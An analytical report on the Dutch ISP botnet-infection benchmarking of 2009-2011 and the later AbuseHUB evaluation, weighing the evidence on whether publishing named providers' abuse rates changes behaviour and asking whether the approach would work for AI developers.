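# Publishing abuse rates by provider: the Dutch internet-provider precedent and whether it would work for AI developers

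## Why providers underinvest in stopping abuse, and what a published comparison could change

An abuse-rate comparison compares companies by how much harmful activity comes from their services, adjusted for their number of customers. Security researchers developed the method for internet companies, because criminals hijack customers' computers to send spam, steal passwords and attack websites. Between 2009 and 2011, a group at Delft University of Technology applied it to Dutch internet service providers (ISPs), the companies that connect homes and businesses to the internet. *Security Reputation Metrics* (Korczyński and Noroozian, 2023) describes such comparisons as a way to encourage companies to spend on security when their financial incentives favour other choices. AI developers also have customers who use their products to harm other people, which raises the question of whether the method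 would work for them.

### Infected machines and who pays for them

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely. The computer worms of the early 2000s were loud and disruptive, and the people who wrote them mostly wanted notoriety. *Patching security governance* (van Eeten, 2017) recounts how criminals out for profit then took over. They preferred software that stayed quiet and kept the victim's machine running so that they could go on using it. Most of the resulting attacks hit third parties, and the machine's owner often doesn't know anything is wrong.

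Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. In *Security Economics and European Policy*, Anderson, Böhme and colleagues compare an infected PC to a factory whose smoke drifts over the people downwind. The PC's owner has little reason to pay for a clean-up that mainly helps strangers. The ISP did not cause the infection, but it can do more about the problem than almost anyone else, because it controls the machine's connection and can phone or write to the customer.

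In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) checked whether ISPs are the right place to intervene. They used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever published or used, so practically everything it received was spam. About 138 million internet addresses connected to it between 2005 and 2008. Estimates of the number of ISPs in the world range from 4,000 to 100,000, but just 50 accounted for more than half of those addresses, which is few enough for a regulator to approach individually.

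Those companies pay for every clean-up, though. ISP staff interviewed for Van Eeten and Bauer's *Economics of Malware* (2008) said an incoming customer call cost about 8 euros and an outgoing one about 16. Van Eeten told the Dutch trade publication Computable that one or two calls a year wipe out the profit on a home internet customer. Quarantining infected customers, which means restricting their connection until they clean the machine, makes some of them call and may also make them leave. Clayton (2011) points out that an ISP that threatens to disconnect customers while refusing them free technical help risks alienating them for little gain.

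ISPs cleaned up some infected machines, but on a small scale. One ISP with over four million customers was contacting around 1,000 of them a month. Security researchers at the time typically estimated that about 5 percent of machines were infected, which would mean 200,000 on that network. Even a 1 percent infection rate would mean 40,000.

ISPs did have reasons to act, although a committee of the British House of Lords concluded in 2007 that they had none. Every ISP that van Eeten and Bauer interviewed described substantial efforts. Infections led to customer calls and complaints from other networks, which cost money to handle. An ISP that ignored the problem also risked its reputation, its standing with security staff elsewhere, and blacklisting, in which other networks list addresses that send spam and refuse their mail. In 2007 spammers opened large numbers of webmail accounts at a Dutch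 ISP, other networks blocked all its outgoing mail, and some 30,000 customers called in a single day. At 8 euros a call, that day's calls cost 240,000 euros, and the calls continued for several days. The interviews may overstate ISPs' efforts, as the researchers acknowledge, because ISPs that agree to talk about malware are probably better than average and were describing their own conduct. It is still plausible that an ISP cleans up as long as doing so saves it money, and stops well before the point that would make sense if it also counted the victims' losses.

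Van Eeten and colleagues found hundredfold differences in the number of infected machines among ISPs of similar size, and more than tenfold differences within a single country. The mix of customers probably explains some of that gap. But companies facing the same laws and similar price competition still got very different results. That suggests managers had some choice in how they handled abuse, and a ranking is useful only if they do.

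### What buyers cannot see

A household choosing an ISP can compare price and speed, but not how many infected machines each network has or how quickly anyone deals with them. This is an information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows more than the buyer about the product. The economist George Akerlof argued in 1970 that used-car buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will not pay extra for the good one, so sellers have little reason to offer it. By the same logic, an ISP that spends heavily on clean-up wins no customers by doing so.

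People in the industry often knew no more than customers did. Quarterman recalled on the RIPE Labs website asking people at an e-crime workshop and a network operators' meeting which organisations let out the most spam. Nobody knew, though many could guess.

An ISP may not know how many infections it has either. Much of what it learns about them comes from outside, through complaints and through abuse feeds, which regularly send networks data on the infected or misused machines they host. Some of that data comes from spam traps, and some from sinkholes, which are servers that defenders put in place of the criminals' control server so that infected machines reveal their addresses when they try to contact it. An ISP that takes few feeds sees few infections and can sincerely believe its network is clean. One ISP told van Eeten and Bauer that the complaints it received covered only a small percentage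 of the compromised machines it could see on its own network.

Researchers count the infected addresses they see in each ISP's network per day and divide by the number of subscribers to get an infection rate. They count by the day because ISPs reassign addresses, so one machine can show up under several over a longer period. Dividing by size is called normalisation, and it can reverse a ranking. Suppose one ISP has 2 million subscribers and 10,000 infected addresses a day, while another has 200,000 subscribers and 3,000 infected addresses. The first has more infected addresses, but its rate is 0.5 percent, against 1.5 percent for the second. Van Eeten and colleagues found that large ISPs did slightly better per subscriber than small ones. Many people in the industry had believed that large ISPs were the worst performers, because their names kept appearing on lists of raw totals.

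### Four routes from a comparison to a change in behaviour

Publishing abuse rates has an effect only if somebody reacts to them, and the clearest account of who that might be comes from research on hospitals. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) distinguishes three mechanisms: patients choose better hospitals, hospitals protect their reputation, and professionals respond to feedback because they care about standards. The security research suggests four mechanisms, divided somewhat differently.

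**Customers switch.** This requires a public comparison that ordinary people can read, a real alternative supplier, and customers who care about the thing measured. The last condition is a hard one for botnets, because the damage falls on others and a "better" ISP is one more likely to cut you off. The evidence to look for is subscribers moving from low-ranked to high-ranked companies after publication. Hibbard and colleagues looked for the equivalent in Wisconsin, where an employers' group had published safety ratings of 24 hospitals and had them inserted in the Madison newspaper. They found no shift in market share, even though patients have a much more direct stake in a hospital's safety than subscribers have in an ISP's infection rate. (Most doctors in the area worked with only one hospital, which may have limited patients' choice.)

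**Peers and professional pride.** This route relies on how a company looks to others in the trade. Security staff at different ISPs know each other and trade favours, so if a company ignores complaints, other ISPs may ignore its complaints or block its traffic. The route needs a community small enough for members to notice one another, a measure they accept as fair, and some agreement on what good conduct is. ISPs agreed only partly on that. In a survey that Anderson and colleagues cite, 41 percent of ISP respondents thought they should clean up infected machines, 30 percent disagreed and the rest were unsure. If this route works, the worst-performing ISPs should improve even without losing customers or hearing from officials.

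**Staff win budget from their own board.** Security staff often want to do more than their managers will pay for. At one ISP, it took them years to get approval to block port 25, which infected machines use to send mail directly. The block cost nothing, but the business side was afraid of annoying clients. Managers found it hard to estimate what a security purchase would save, and some had already bought "magic boxes" from vendors who promised too much. A figure showing the company behind its rivals gives staff an argument that doesn't depend on such an estimate. This only helps if the staff are willing to use it and the board minds being last. Budget requests that cite the comparison, followed by new spending, would be good evidence that this happens. Van Eeten reports that staff at the worst Dutch ISPs asked for the results so they could make this case to their boards.

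**Regulators can see which companies to press.** With a published comparison, an official can visit the two worst companies instead of writing to every company about the country's botnet problem. This requires legal powers or a credible threat of new rules, and few enough companies to deal with one by one. Strong evidence for this effect would be improvement that follows official contact and is concentrated in the companies contacted. The available evidence is less direct. In the simplest analysis by van Eeten and colleagues, ISPs in countries that had joined the London Action Plan, an international anti-spam initiative, had 12 percent fewer infections on average, but the result changed with the statistical model. Van Eeten later called the relation robust. However, membership may just be a sign of a government that takes security seriously in general.

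If infection rates fall after a comparison is published, any of the four routes could explain the fall. The comparison may also have had no effect, since infections rise and fall for other reasons, such as a software update or the arrest of a gang. Telling these explanations apart requires either a control group or direct evidence of what people inside the companies did.

### League tables and private benchmarks

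A league table publicly ranks named providers by a common measure of abuse. A private benchmark makes the same comparison but shows it only to the providers compared, sometimes with a ministry present. Customers can respond only to a league table, while peers and staff can respond to either, as can a regulator who sees the private results.

In 2008, Anderson and colleagues recommended that the European Union's network security agency collect and publish figures on the spam and other bad traffic coming from European ISPs. They also noted that ISPs have an incentive to undercount once somebody holds them to account, and that ISPs keep their customer numbers, which are needed to calculate any rate, secret. A private meeting may get more cooperation from ISPs but put less pressure on them.

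The Wisconsin hospitals offer a rare direct test of public against private reporting. A public report covered 24 hospitals, and researchers randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a confidential report on their own performance or no report. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) gives the first results. After nine months, the public-report hospitals were running an average of 3.4 out of seven possible improvement activities in obstetrics, compared with 2.5 for hospitals with a private report and 2.0 for those with none. Eight of the public-report hospitals had started with poor obstetrics scores, and two years later only one still did. Among the other poor scorers, about two-thirds of those with a private report and a slightly smaller share of those with no report had not improved.

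This favours publication, but less strongly than it first appears. The 24 hospitals were selected because they were in one region, rather than at random. When the researchers adjusted for hospital size, private reports also did better than no report, and the difference between public and private reports disappeared unless they excluded one large hospital whose rating had fallen. Another drawback of publicity was that staff at the publicly rated hospitals were the most sceptical about the data, especially where scores were worst.

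### Measuring abuse or measuring policies

Comparisons also differ in what they measure. An outcome measure records the abuse itself, such as how many machines are infected or how long a fake banking page stays online. An input measure records what a company has done or promised to do about abuse, such as adopting a policy or buying a filter.

Inputs are easier to collect but can mislead badly. In a 2006 survey by the EU's network security agency, 75 percent of ISPs reported quarantining infected machines. An ISP that quarantined a handful of customers counted the same as one that quarantined thousands. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also measures inputs, by grading AI companies' written safety commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest on safeguards against misuse, at 40 percent each. A company could raise that score by writing a more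 precise document, even if misuse of its models did not fall.

Outcome measures come closer to what matters, but they depend on what outsiders can see. An ISP that blocks port 25 can disappear from a spam trap's records while its customers' machines stay infected. This effect was often brief, because the infected machines switched to the ISP's own mail servers and the spam returned within about a month. Criminals may also target one company more than another for reasons unrelated to its efforts, and dividing by the number of subscribers corrects only for size.

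### AI developers as intermediaries

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in a similar position to ISPs. They serve many users, a few of whom use the system for fraud, cyberattacks or making abusive images. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that when a model makes hacking easier, the harm falls mainly on victims and institutions, not on the developer or its users. Developers also decide who gets access and which safeguards to build in, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that this gives them far more leverage over misuse than the businesses that deploy their models. A game-theoretic model in Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) shows that the company supplying the underlying AI model may underinvest in safety because it captures only part of the benefit.

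Some researchers doubt that disclosure would be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that where the externality is large and outsiders can see little, only liability rules will restore the incentive to stop abuse. For ISPs, Anderson and colleagues proposed both publication and fixed penalties for slow clean-up, and judged the penalties most likely to move the worst performers. The more hopeful view rests largely on the Dutch case, in which Korczyński and Noroozian credit infection-rate comparisons with getting ISPs to subscribe to abuse feeds and deal with infected machines. This report tests the claim that publishing comparable misuse rates for named AI developers would similarly push them to invest in safeguards.

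## The private comparison of Dutch internet providers, 2009 to 2011

### An agreement without numbers

In August 2009, fourteen Dutch ISPs signed an agreement to tackle botnets together. They committed to sharing information about infections, notifying affected customers and quarantining their computers. According to Dark Reading's *Dutch ISPs Sign Anti-Botnet Treaty* (2009), the fourteen companies covered 98 percent of the consumer market. OPTA, then the Dutch telecoms regulator, had initiated the project and took part in the negotiations, but did not sign.

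Acting together made sense for the ISPs, because if all of them quarantine infected customers, an annoyed customer can't switch to a more lenient provider. But this works only if each company does its share, and the agreement gave nobody a way to check. Van Eeten told Computable that the agreement contained a few fairly general sentences and no numerical promises.

The Ministry of Economic Affairs wanted to know what the ISPs were really doing and whether they should do more. In 2010, as Computable reported, it asked van Eeten's group at Delft to benchmark them by the number of infected machines in their networks. The researchers would establish the facts, and the ministry would decide how to respond. Van Eeten did not think ISPs should have to deal with every infected machine, since they had neither infected the machines nor owned them, but he thought asking nothing of the ISPs made no sense.

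His group had just finished the spam-trap study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Computable reported that between 63 and 69 percent of the spam sources were in the networks of just 200 ISPs. The Dutch agreement was among well-known ISPs, so it would have missed most infected machines if they had been in universities and offices, or with small, short-lived ISPs that officials could not find. On the blog of the Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who study how the internet is run, Van Eeten added that each ISP's performance was quite stable over time, even though the attacks changed quickly.

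### From a spam message to an infection rate

Nobody has a complete list of infected machines, so researchers rely on incomplete data. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016), a later report from the same group, describes two ways of collecting it. One is to watch from outside for the things infected machines do, such as sending spam or attacking other computers. This picks up machines from many botnets, along with some that are not infected. The other is to get inside a single botnet's communications, for example with a sinkhole. Almost every machine found this way is infected, but the researchers see only that one botnet out of hundreds.

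The Dutch study took its outside view from the spam trap and from DShield, a system that pools records of attempted break-ins from many networks. It took its inside view from sinkholes for Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, infected computers tried to contact a different set of internet domains to receive instructions. Defenders created the sinkholes by registering some of those domains and logging every connection. The domains hosted no content, so nobody else had a reason to visit them.

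Each source is incomplete. No one had detected criminals using Conficker for anything large, so an ISP might reasonably deal with those infections last and look worse in the Conficker data than in the spam data. Van Eeten and colleagues also cite research in which an infected machine typically had less than a one percent chance of appearing in two abuse feeds at once. A gap between two ISPs is therefore much more convincing if the same ISP does worse in all three sources than if it does worse in only one.

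Each sighting consists of an internet address and a time. The internet is made up of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each with its own registered number. To connect a sighting to an ISP, the researchers first used historical records to look up which network held the address at that time. Matching networks to companies was harder, because the researchers knew of no database that did it. They worked through the registration records by hand and used industry reports and news stories to sort out mergers and name changes. One company often runs several networks (KPN, the former state telephone company, had seven in the 2016 report), so overlooking one would make the company look cleaner than it was.

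An ISP's count of addresses can also be higher or lower than its number of infected machines. Reassignment inflates the count because one machine can appear under several addresses. Home routers lower it because every device in the house shares one address, so three infected computers count once. The two errors partly cancel out, but to a different extent at each ISP, which can distort a ranking.

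Counting by the day limits the first error, since earlier research had found that reassignment distorts the numbers only over periods longer than 24 hours. But a daily count can miss many infected machines, because they won't all send spam or contact a sinkhole on a given day. Daily counts work for comparing ISPs, but not for estimating the total number of infected customers. For totals, the researchers used longer periods, and they trusted a pattern more if it appeared in both the daily and the longer counts.

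The spam trap in the OECD study also recorded how much spam each address sent, which allowed another check. An address shared by many machines should send a lot of spam, while a machine that keeps changing address should send only a little from each. Van Eeten and colleagues compared spam per address with other researchers' estimates of how quickly addresses were reassigned in different countries. The rank correlation was −0.88, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. That is roughly what one would expect if spam volume can correct for reassignment.

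Finally, the researchers divided by the number of subscribers, which they took from a commercial database on the telecoms market. The table below shows an invented example with two ISPs, assuming that the same machines stay infected all month and all show up every day.

| | ISP A | ISP B |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Infected addresses per day | 1,000 | 400 |
| Infected addresses per day, per million subscribers | 500 | 1,000 |
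| Different addresses over 30 days, if A never reassigns them and B does so daily | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Different addresses over 30 days, per million subscribers | 500 | 30,000 |

Dividing by subscribers again reverses the order. The length of the count also matters. In the last two rows, the infections are the same, but counting over a month turns a twofold difference into a sixtyfold one.

Comparing abuse rates per subscriber is fair only if the companies have similar kinds of customers. In the 2016 report, van Eeten and colleagues compared only networks that mainly sold broadband to consumers. They left out the Dutch university network and the organisation that runs the .nl domain, because neither has subscribers in the ordinary sense.

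### What the Dutch figures showed

*Internet Service Providers and Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Asghari and colleagues, 2011) applied the method to the Dutch market. The researchers found about 1.1 million Dutch addresses in the three sources, according to their summary on the Internet Governance Project blog. More than 80 percent belonged to ISPs, and most of the rest were in the university network or at hosting providers, which rent out servers and web space. Dutch ISPs typically let customers keep the same address for a year or longer, so reassignment was less of a problem than elsewhere. The researchers conservatively estimated that the roughly 900,000 addresses at ISPs represented 450,000 to 900,000 subscribers.

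An estimated 5 to 10 percent of Dutch broadband subscribers had a computer in a botnet at some point in 2009. In the Internet Governance Project's *Dutch Study*, van Eeten described this rate as similar to that in most other Western countries. The estimate covers the whole year, so the share on any given day would have been lower.

The data covered January 2009 to June 2010, and the researchers gave each company a code instead of a name. The raw numbers roughly followed company size, but the rates per subscriber did not. Of the three large ISPs, NL13 did very well, NL06 was average and NL05 did rather badly, with rates differing by up to a factor of three. All three worked under the same rules and in much the same market.

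An ISP's score could depend partly on its customers. People who share a lot of pirated software, for example, may pick up more infections whatever their provider does. When the researchers asked about this, these three ISPs said they thought their customers were quite similar, though customer differences might explain some of the gap. They pointed to differences in how they dealt with infections.

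The best performer had automated nearly all of its abuse handling. Its system read several publicly available abuse feeds as they came in, checked each report for false alarms, and contacted and quarantined the customer once the evidence passed a set threshold. It was also the only one of the ISPs with a full quarantine network. Many customers got their telephone and television over the same line, so the ISP needed a way to restrict web access without cutting off the phone. It also needed to let customers out of quarantine once they had cleaned their machines. An ISP without such a network could only shut down the whole connection, so it would naturally be more reluctant to act and would leave more infections alone.

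Automation costs money to set up, but it also reduces the staff time and customer support needed for each additional case, so the same budget covers more customers. In a comparison across sixty countries, Asghari (2016, *Cybersecurity via Intermediaries*) found lower infection rates at large ISPs and took this as a sign that automation helps. But large ISPs differ from small ones in other ways, and in the Dutch case the explanation that automation helped comes from the companies themselves and rests on one ISP that did well.

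Van Eeten recalls that all the ISPs, including those in the 2009 agreement, were cleaning up only a fraction of the infected machines, and that the researchers had more data on infections than the ISPs did. Much of this data was available free from volunteer organisations such as Shadowserver, which collects data on botnets, but the ISPs had never made the effort to get it. The researchers recommended that they do so, perhaps jointly to save money, and this led to the shared data service AbuseHUB.

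### The closed meeting

Van Eeten's 2017 article contains the main account of how the ISPs reacted. The researchers asked the ISPs for comments on the method before calculating any results. Once the ISPs supported the method, the researchers calculated the infection rates and presented them at a closed meeting that only the ISPs attended. Van Eeten gives no date for the meeting. In 2010 he told Computable that the group would hold a technical workshop for the fourteen ISPs that October.

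The order probably mattered, because a company that agrees to a measure before seeing its own score finds it harder to reject that measure later.

After this meeting, staff of the worst-performing ISPs asked for the report so they could take it to their boards. Over the following months these ISPs improved quickly, and their infection rate fell below the market average.

Customers could not have caused this, because they could not look up their own provider's results. The ministry released an anonymised version of the report, in English. The confidential findings went only to the ministry and the ISPs in the agreement, according to the Internet Governance Project post. The coded comparison included just three large ISPs, so someone in the trade could perhaps have guessed which was which.

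This was a private benchmark. In a later conference talk, *Hacks, Sticks and Carrots*, van Eeten listed the ISP comparison under "peer pressure" and treated naming and shaming as a separate method. His account of the staff's requests also fits the idea that a comparison helps security teams get money from their boards. Officials may also have had an influence. Van Eeten's description mentions no officials at the meeting, but the ministry had commissioned the study and received the confidential results. He had told Computable beforehand that the study would let the ministry check whether the ISPs were keeping their promises, so everyone at the meeting had reason to think the ministry would know which ISP ranked last.

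In a Delft master's thesis, *Incentivising Botnet Mitigation*, Spruit (2014) wrote that the ISPs competed for customers, were vulnerable to brand damage, and feared that their infection numbers would become public. That fear can be read as an argument for publication, because companies will work to avoid a bad public score. It also helps explain why a researcher who needed the ISPs' cooperation would offer them a closed meeting.

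### How the story came to be about metrics in general

In their 2023 encyclopedia entry, Korczyński and Noroozian credit infection-rate comparisons with changing what Dutch ISPs did. They do not say that anyone published the rates by provider name. But they also present metrics as a way to inform customers about the security of the services they buy, so a reader could easily conclude that Dutch customers had seen a ranking of providers.

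In December 2014, nearly four years after the study, Spruit was still designing a reputation system for ISPs. One of his two designs borrowed from the methods of credit rating agencies, and the other added up each ISP's rank in several data sources. In 2016, van Eeten and colleagues recommended that the government "start working towards publicly available metrics of abuse" so that good providers could distinguish themselves from lax ones. The public version of their report still used codes in place of the ISPs' names.

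The encyclopedia entry cites that 2016 report, an evaluation of AbuseHUB, for its claim and omits van Eeten's 2017 article, which describes the closed meeting. The report supports the part of the claim about abuse feeds fairly well. According to the report, the earlier Dutch study found that ISPs used only a limited set of abuse feeds, which led to a recommendation that they take in more, and then to AbuseHUB. AbuseHUB's members did end up with far more data on their infected customers.

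That line doesn't depend on a ranking, though. The ISPs learned that they were all missing infections that outsiders could see, and each could have learned this from a report about its own network alone. The government also helped pay for AbuseHUB. In a letter to parliament, it linked AbuseHUB to a May 2011 action plan on botnets and to one-off support from the Ministry of Economic Affairs. So outside measurement and public money both contributed to the improvement in data. The comparison between ISPs may have added urgency, but the evidence for its separate effect comes from what happened at the worst performers.

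### Did the comparison cause the improvement?

That evidence is a few sentences by the leader of the research team, published about six years after the study. He was well placed to know what happened, but he had an interest in the method's success, and no independent account from the ISPs backs his up. He does not say how many ISPs improved, by how much, over how many months or in which of the data sources. The data source matters because an ISP can change what outsiders see without cleaning any infected computers. For example, it could block its customers' computers from contacting the Conficker sinkholes, and the infections would vanish from that source. Nothing suggests that a Dutch ISP did this, but a fall in all three sources would have ruled it out.

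There was also no control group. Nobody withheld the results from some of the ISPs to see whether they would improve anyway.

Some improvement would have been likely even if the meeting had changed nothing. A company that comes last has often had both bad practices and bad luck, such as new malware that happened to hit its customers hardest. The bad luck tends not to repeat, so the company's next score is usually better, an effect called regression to the mean. This is less of a concern here than in many before-and-after comparisons, because the published rates covered eighteen months and the OECD study had found that ISPs' performance was stable over time.

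Falling below the market average is also a hard test, because an ISP's own improvement lowers the average. Suppose three ISPs of equal size have 300, 200 and 100 infected addresses per million subscribers. If the other two stay where they are, the worst has to get below 150, half its old rate, to beat the new average. If an ISP had done badly partly by chance, its rate would normally move back toward the average but not past it. A software update or police operation that cut infections everywhere cannot easily explain the change either, because van Eeten compares these ISPs with the market, and such a cut would have left them in much the same order.

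Other pressures may also have led the ISPs to act. They had already agreed in 2009 to notify and quarantine infected customers, and the worst performers may have been building the systems to do so before they saw their scores. The government was also preparing its botnet plan. Van Eeten attributes ISPs' willingness to act to a mix of soft pressure, the effect of benchmarking on their reputation, and cheaper clean-up through shared costs. He also mentions the threat that regulators would step in if the companies did nothing. In the 2016 report, his group found signs that Dutch clean-up had sped up slightly relative to other countries, beginning before AbuseHUB opened. That timing is equally consistent with an effect of the benchmark or of the 2009 agreement.

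Shortly before the worst-performing ISPs improved, their staff asked for the report so they could use the results to seek money from their boards. This request most closely links the improvement to the comparison. Van Eeten does not say whether the boards approved the money or what the ISPs spent it on.

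## The shared Dutch abuse-data service and what its evaluation found

In July 2012, after the Delft researchers found that Dutch ISPs were missing many infections, a group of ISPs founded the Abuse Information Exchange to collect abuse feeds jointly. The association built AbuseHUB, a clearinghouse that gathers the feeds and passes each member the data about its own customers. In their 2016 evaluation of AbuseHUB, van Eeten and colleagues count nine ISPs among the founders (Computable lists eight), along with SIDN, which runs the .nl domain, and Surfnet, the national research and education network. The members served more than 90 percent of the Dutch broadband market.

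According to *AbuseHUB* (Hesselman, 2013), SIDN decided in April 2012 to help the ISPs by paying part of the development costs, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs did the same in August. A trial version started in July 2013, and the first full version followed on 14 November. Any improvement before the trial began needs an explanation other than AbuseHUB.

### How AbuseHUB worked

AbuseHUB collected reports centrally but left each ISP to deal with its own customers. The association first screened its data suppliers, which SIDN called "reliable notifiers". By 2016 AbuseHUB took in all available Shadowserver feeds, a list of infected machines from the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, and the complaints that Microsoft and AOL receive when their email users mark a message as spam. It sorted the reports by network and sent each member its share. During a trial from 4 July to 21 October 2013,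 it handled 1.4 million reports, or about 13,000 a day.

The abuse desk, the team at an ISP that handles such reports, then had to decide whether to contact the customer. A false alarm costs a phone call and annoys someone whose computer is fine, while ignoring a correct report leaves a machine infected. AbuseHUB therefore added indicators of quality to the data. The evaluators list several things an abuse desk needs to know, such as how often a source raises false alarms, whether a person or a machine made the report, and how accurate the recorded time is. (ISPs reassign addresses, so a wrong time can point to the wrong household.)

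Each ISP set its own rules for when to warn or quarantine a customer. At first, ISPs waited until two independent feeds had reported the same customer. The evaluators calculated that under this rule more than 90 percent of reports would lead to no clean-up, because abuse feeds overlap so little.

The low overlap is also a good argument for a clearinghouse, since each new feed mostly adds machines the ISP has not seen before. AbuseHUB also gave police officers and researchers, who sometimes find infected machines, one place to send their data. They rarely have time to contact every ISP separately, and data that arrives a few weeks late is useless for clean-up.

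By 2016 neither the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre nor the banks had supplied data, although SIDN had reported in 2014 that the association was talking to the centre about doing so. The banks could tell that some customers probably had financial malware, but they worried about privacy and bad publicity.

Even with these gaps, the evaluators said "unequivocally" that members now received better data. AbuseHUB's feeds went well beyond what any ISP had used in 2011, and beyond what the evaluators could obtain for their own research.

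### Did infections fall faster?

More data reduces infections only if ISPs act on it, so the evaluators also looked for an effect on infections. They used eight data sources. Six were worldwide, including a spam trap, the Conficker sinkholes and records from inside three other botnets. The other two, from Shadowserver, covered only the Netherlands. The evaluators calculated daily infection rates per subscriber, much as in the earlier study, and ranked 60 countries by their ISPs' rates, from 1 (most infected) to 60 (least infected).

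Dutch ISPs ranked between 50 and 60 in all the worldwide sources in 2014 and 2015. The evaluators judged that only Finnish ISPs did consistently better. In the 2015 Conficker data, Dutch ISPs had 7 infected addresses a day per million subscribers, compared with 2 in Finland, 14 in the United States, 47 in the United Kingdom and 145 in Germany.

That is an excellent result, but it does not show that AbuseHUB was the cause. Only three sources went back to 2011, so only they could show a change when AbuseHUB started. The table gives the Dutch ISPs' rank in each. Morto is a worm that breaks into Windows computers by guessing passwords.

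| Data source | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | 58 | 58 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Morto | 56 | 57 | 58 | 56 | 52 |
| Spam | 45 | 53 | 54 | 57 | 56 |

The evaluators considered the 11-place rise in the spam ranking a possible sign of AbuseHUB's effect. But eight of those places came between 2011 and 2012, before even the trial version existed.

Part of the difficulty is that a country already ranked 58th or 59th out of 60 has almost no room to rise, however much it improves. The Dutch Conficker rate fell from 11 to 7 per million between 2014 and 2015. The Dutch rank stayed at 59 because the countries on either side also improved, with Finland going from 5 to 2 and the United States from 21 to 14.

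A flat ranking therefore doesn't show that AbuseHUB failed. The ceiling limits only the ranking, though, and the evaluators also measured how fast infections fell in each country from its own starting level. Dutch infections fell slightly faster than those elsewhere, but this had begun before AbuseHUB opened. The evaluators called the evidence that the launch sped up clean-up "inconclusive" and suggested that AbuseHUB was part of an improvement already under way. This lukewarm verdict is easier to believe because neither the ministry, which had helped pay for AbuseHUB, nor the researchers, who had recommended that ISPs take in more feeds, had much reason to want it.

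The evaluators also compared countries with and without national anti-botnet programmes. They wrote that countries with long-running programmes had lower infection rates, but most of their tables show the opposite. In the 2015 Conficker data, where a higher rank number means fewer infections, six countries with long-running programmes had an average rank of 43, and five countries without one did slightly better, averaging 46. The countries without programmes also did better in four of the other five worldwide sources. With so few countries, these differences mean little, but they don't support the claim that the programmes work.

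### Members and non-members

The evaluators compared AbuseHUB's members with all other Dutch networks. In 2010, about 80 percent of infected addresses were at ISPs and about 20 percent were elsewhere. In the newer data, non-members accounted for 39 percent on average. For 2015 alone, the eight sources add up to about 847 infected addresses a day at members and 855 at non-members.

Non-members' share of infected addresses can grow even if their own numbers don't, because members' numbers are falling. If members went from 800 infected addresses to 300 while everyone else stayed at 200, the non-members' share would double from 20 to 40 percent. In most sources of actual data, members' numbers fell while non-members' numbers stayed fairly flat or fell more slowly, and the evaluators concluded that members had improved faster.

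Membership may not be the reason, though. The members mainly sold home broadband, while the most infected non-members included business ISPs, mobile companies and hosting providers. Home computers often get automatic updates and clean-up tools from Microsoft, whatever their ISP does. The 2010 figure also comes from different data sources and covers ISPs in general, not specifically those that later joined AbuseHUB.

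Hosting providers stood out especially in the spam data, where non-members had 151 infected addresses a day in 2015 and members had 42. That helps explain why the Netherlands as a whole ranked worse for spam that year (42nd of 62 countries) than its ISPs did (56th of 60). A service for ISPs could do little about servers at companies that had not joined.

The best and worst members differed by a factor of ten in some data sources. The evaluators identified members only by codes such as NL05 and left them to work out which practices explained the results. They were cautious partly because the numbers were small. They also lacked subscriber figures over time, so they divided by the number of internet addresses each member held, which is a poorer measure of customer numbers.

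In 2016, two years after AbuseHUB became fully operational, its evaluators advised the government to work towards public metrics, which shows that none existed at the time. They reasoned that some companies could save money by doing nothing while the sector benefited from others' clean-up.

### What the Conficker records showed

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tested national anti-botnet programmes more directly, using Conficker sinkhole records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. The criminals behind Conficker had lost control of it early on, so changes in its size after the peak mostly reflected clean-up, not new attacks.

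The researchers fitted a curve to each country's infections per subscriber. The number first grows towards a limit, reaches a peak, and then shrinks by a constant percentage each week. After the peak, the curve is

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

where H is the height of the peak, t_P is the week in which it occurred, and γ is the clean-up rate. In the median country γ was 0.009, which means that infections fell by about 37 percent a year.

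If the programmes worked, γ should be higher in the countries that had them. The researchers found no sign of this. Their test gave a p-value of 0.54, so if programmes made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

Differences between the countries' peaks were easier to explain. After adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, the researchers could explain 78 percent of the variation with two factors, a country's level of digital development and its use of unlicensed software. Countries with a lot of unlicensed software had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with little, other things being equal. People who use unlicensed Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable it. A prosperous country where most people pay for their software may therefore rank well even if its ISPs do little.

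The study is weaker evidence against AbuseHUB in particular. The full version of AbuseHUB ran for less than a year of the study period, and only a handful of countries had programmes, so the test could easily miss a modest effect. ISPs may also have ignored Conficker because it no longer did much harm, although people involved in the German and Dutch programmes said they had passed the data on. Ignoring it would have been a mistake, because some of the same addresses had more harmful infections. Asghari and colleagues found that 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole passwords, also appeared in the Conficker records over six weeks, or 6 percent when they compared the lists day by day.

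The Netherlands did stand out in how far consumer ISPs' share of its Conficker infections fell, from 72 percent in 2010 to 37 percent in 2013. Among the other countries with programmes, the share fell from 89 to 82 percent in Germany and from 73 to 69 percent in Finland, and rose slightly in Ireland, Japan and South Korea. Dutch ISPs therefore cleaned up faster than other Dutch networks, but most of this must have happened before AbuseHUB's full version opened in November 2013.

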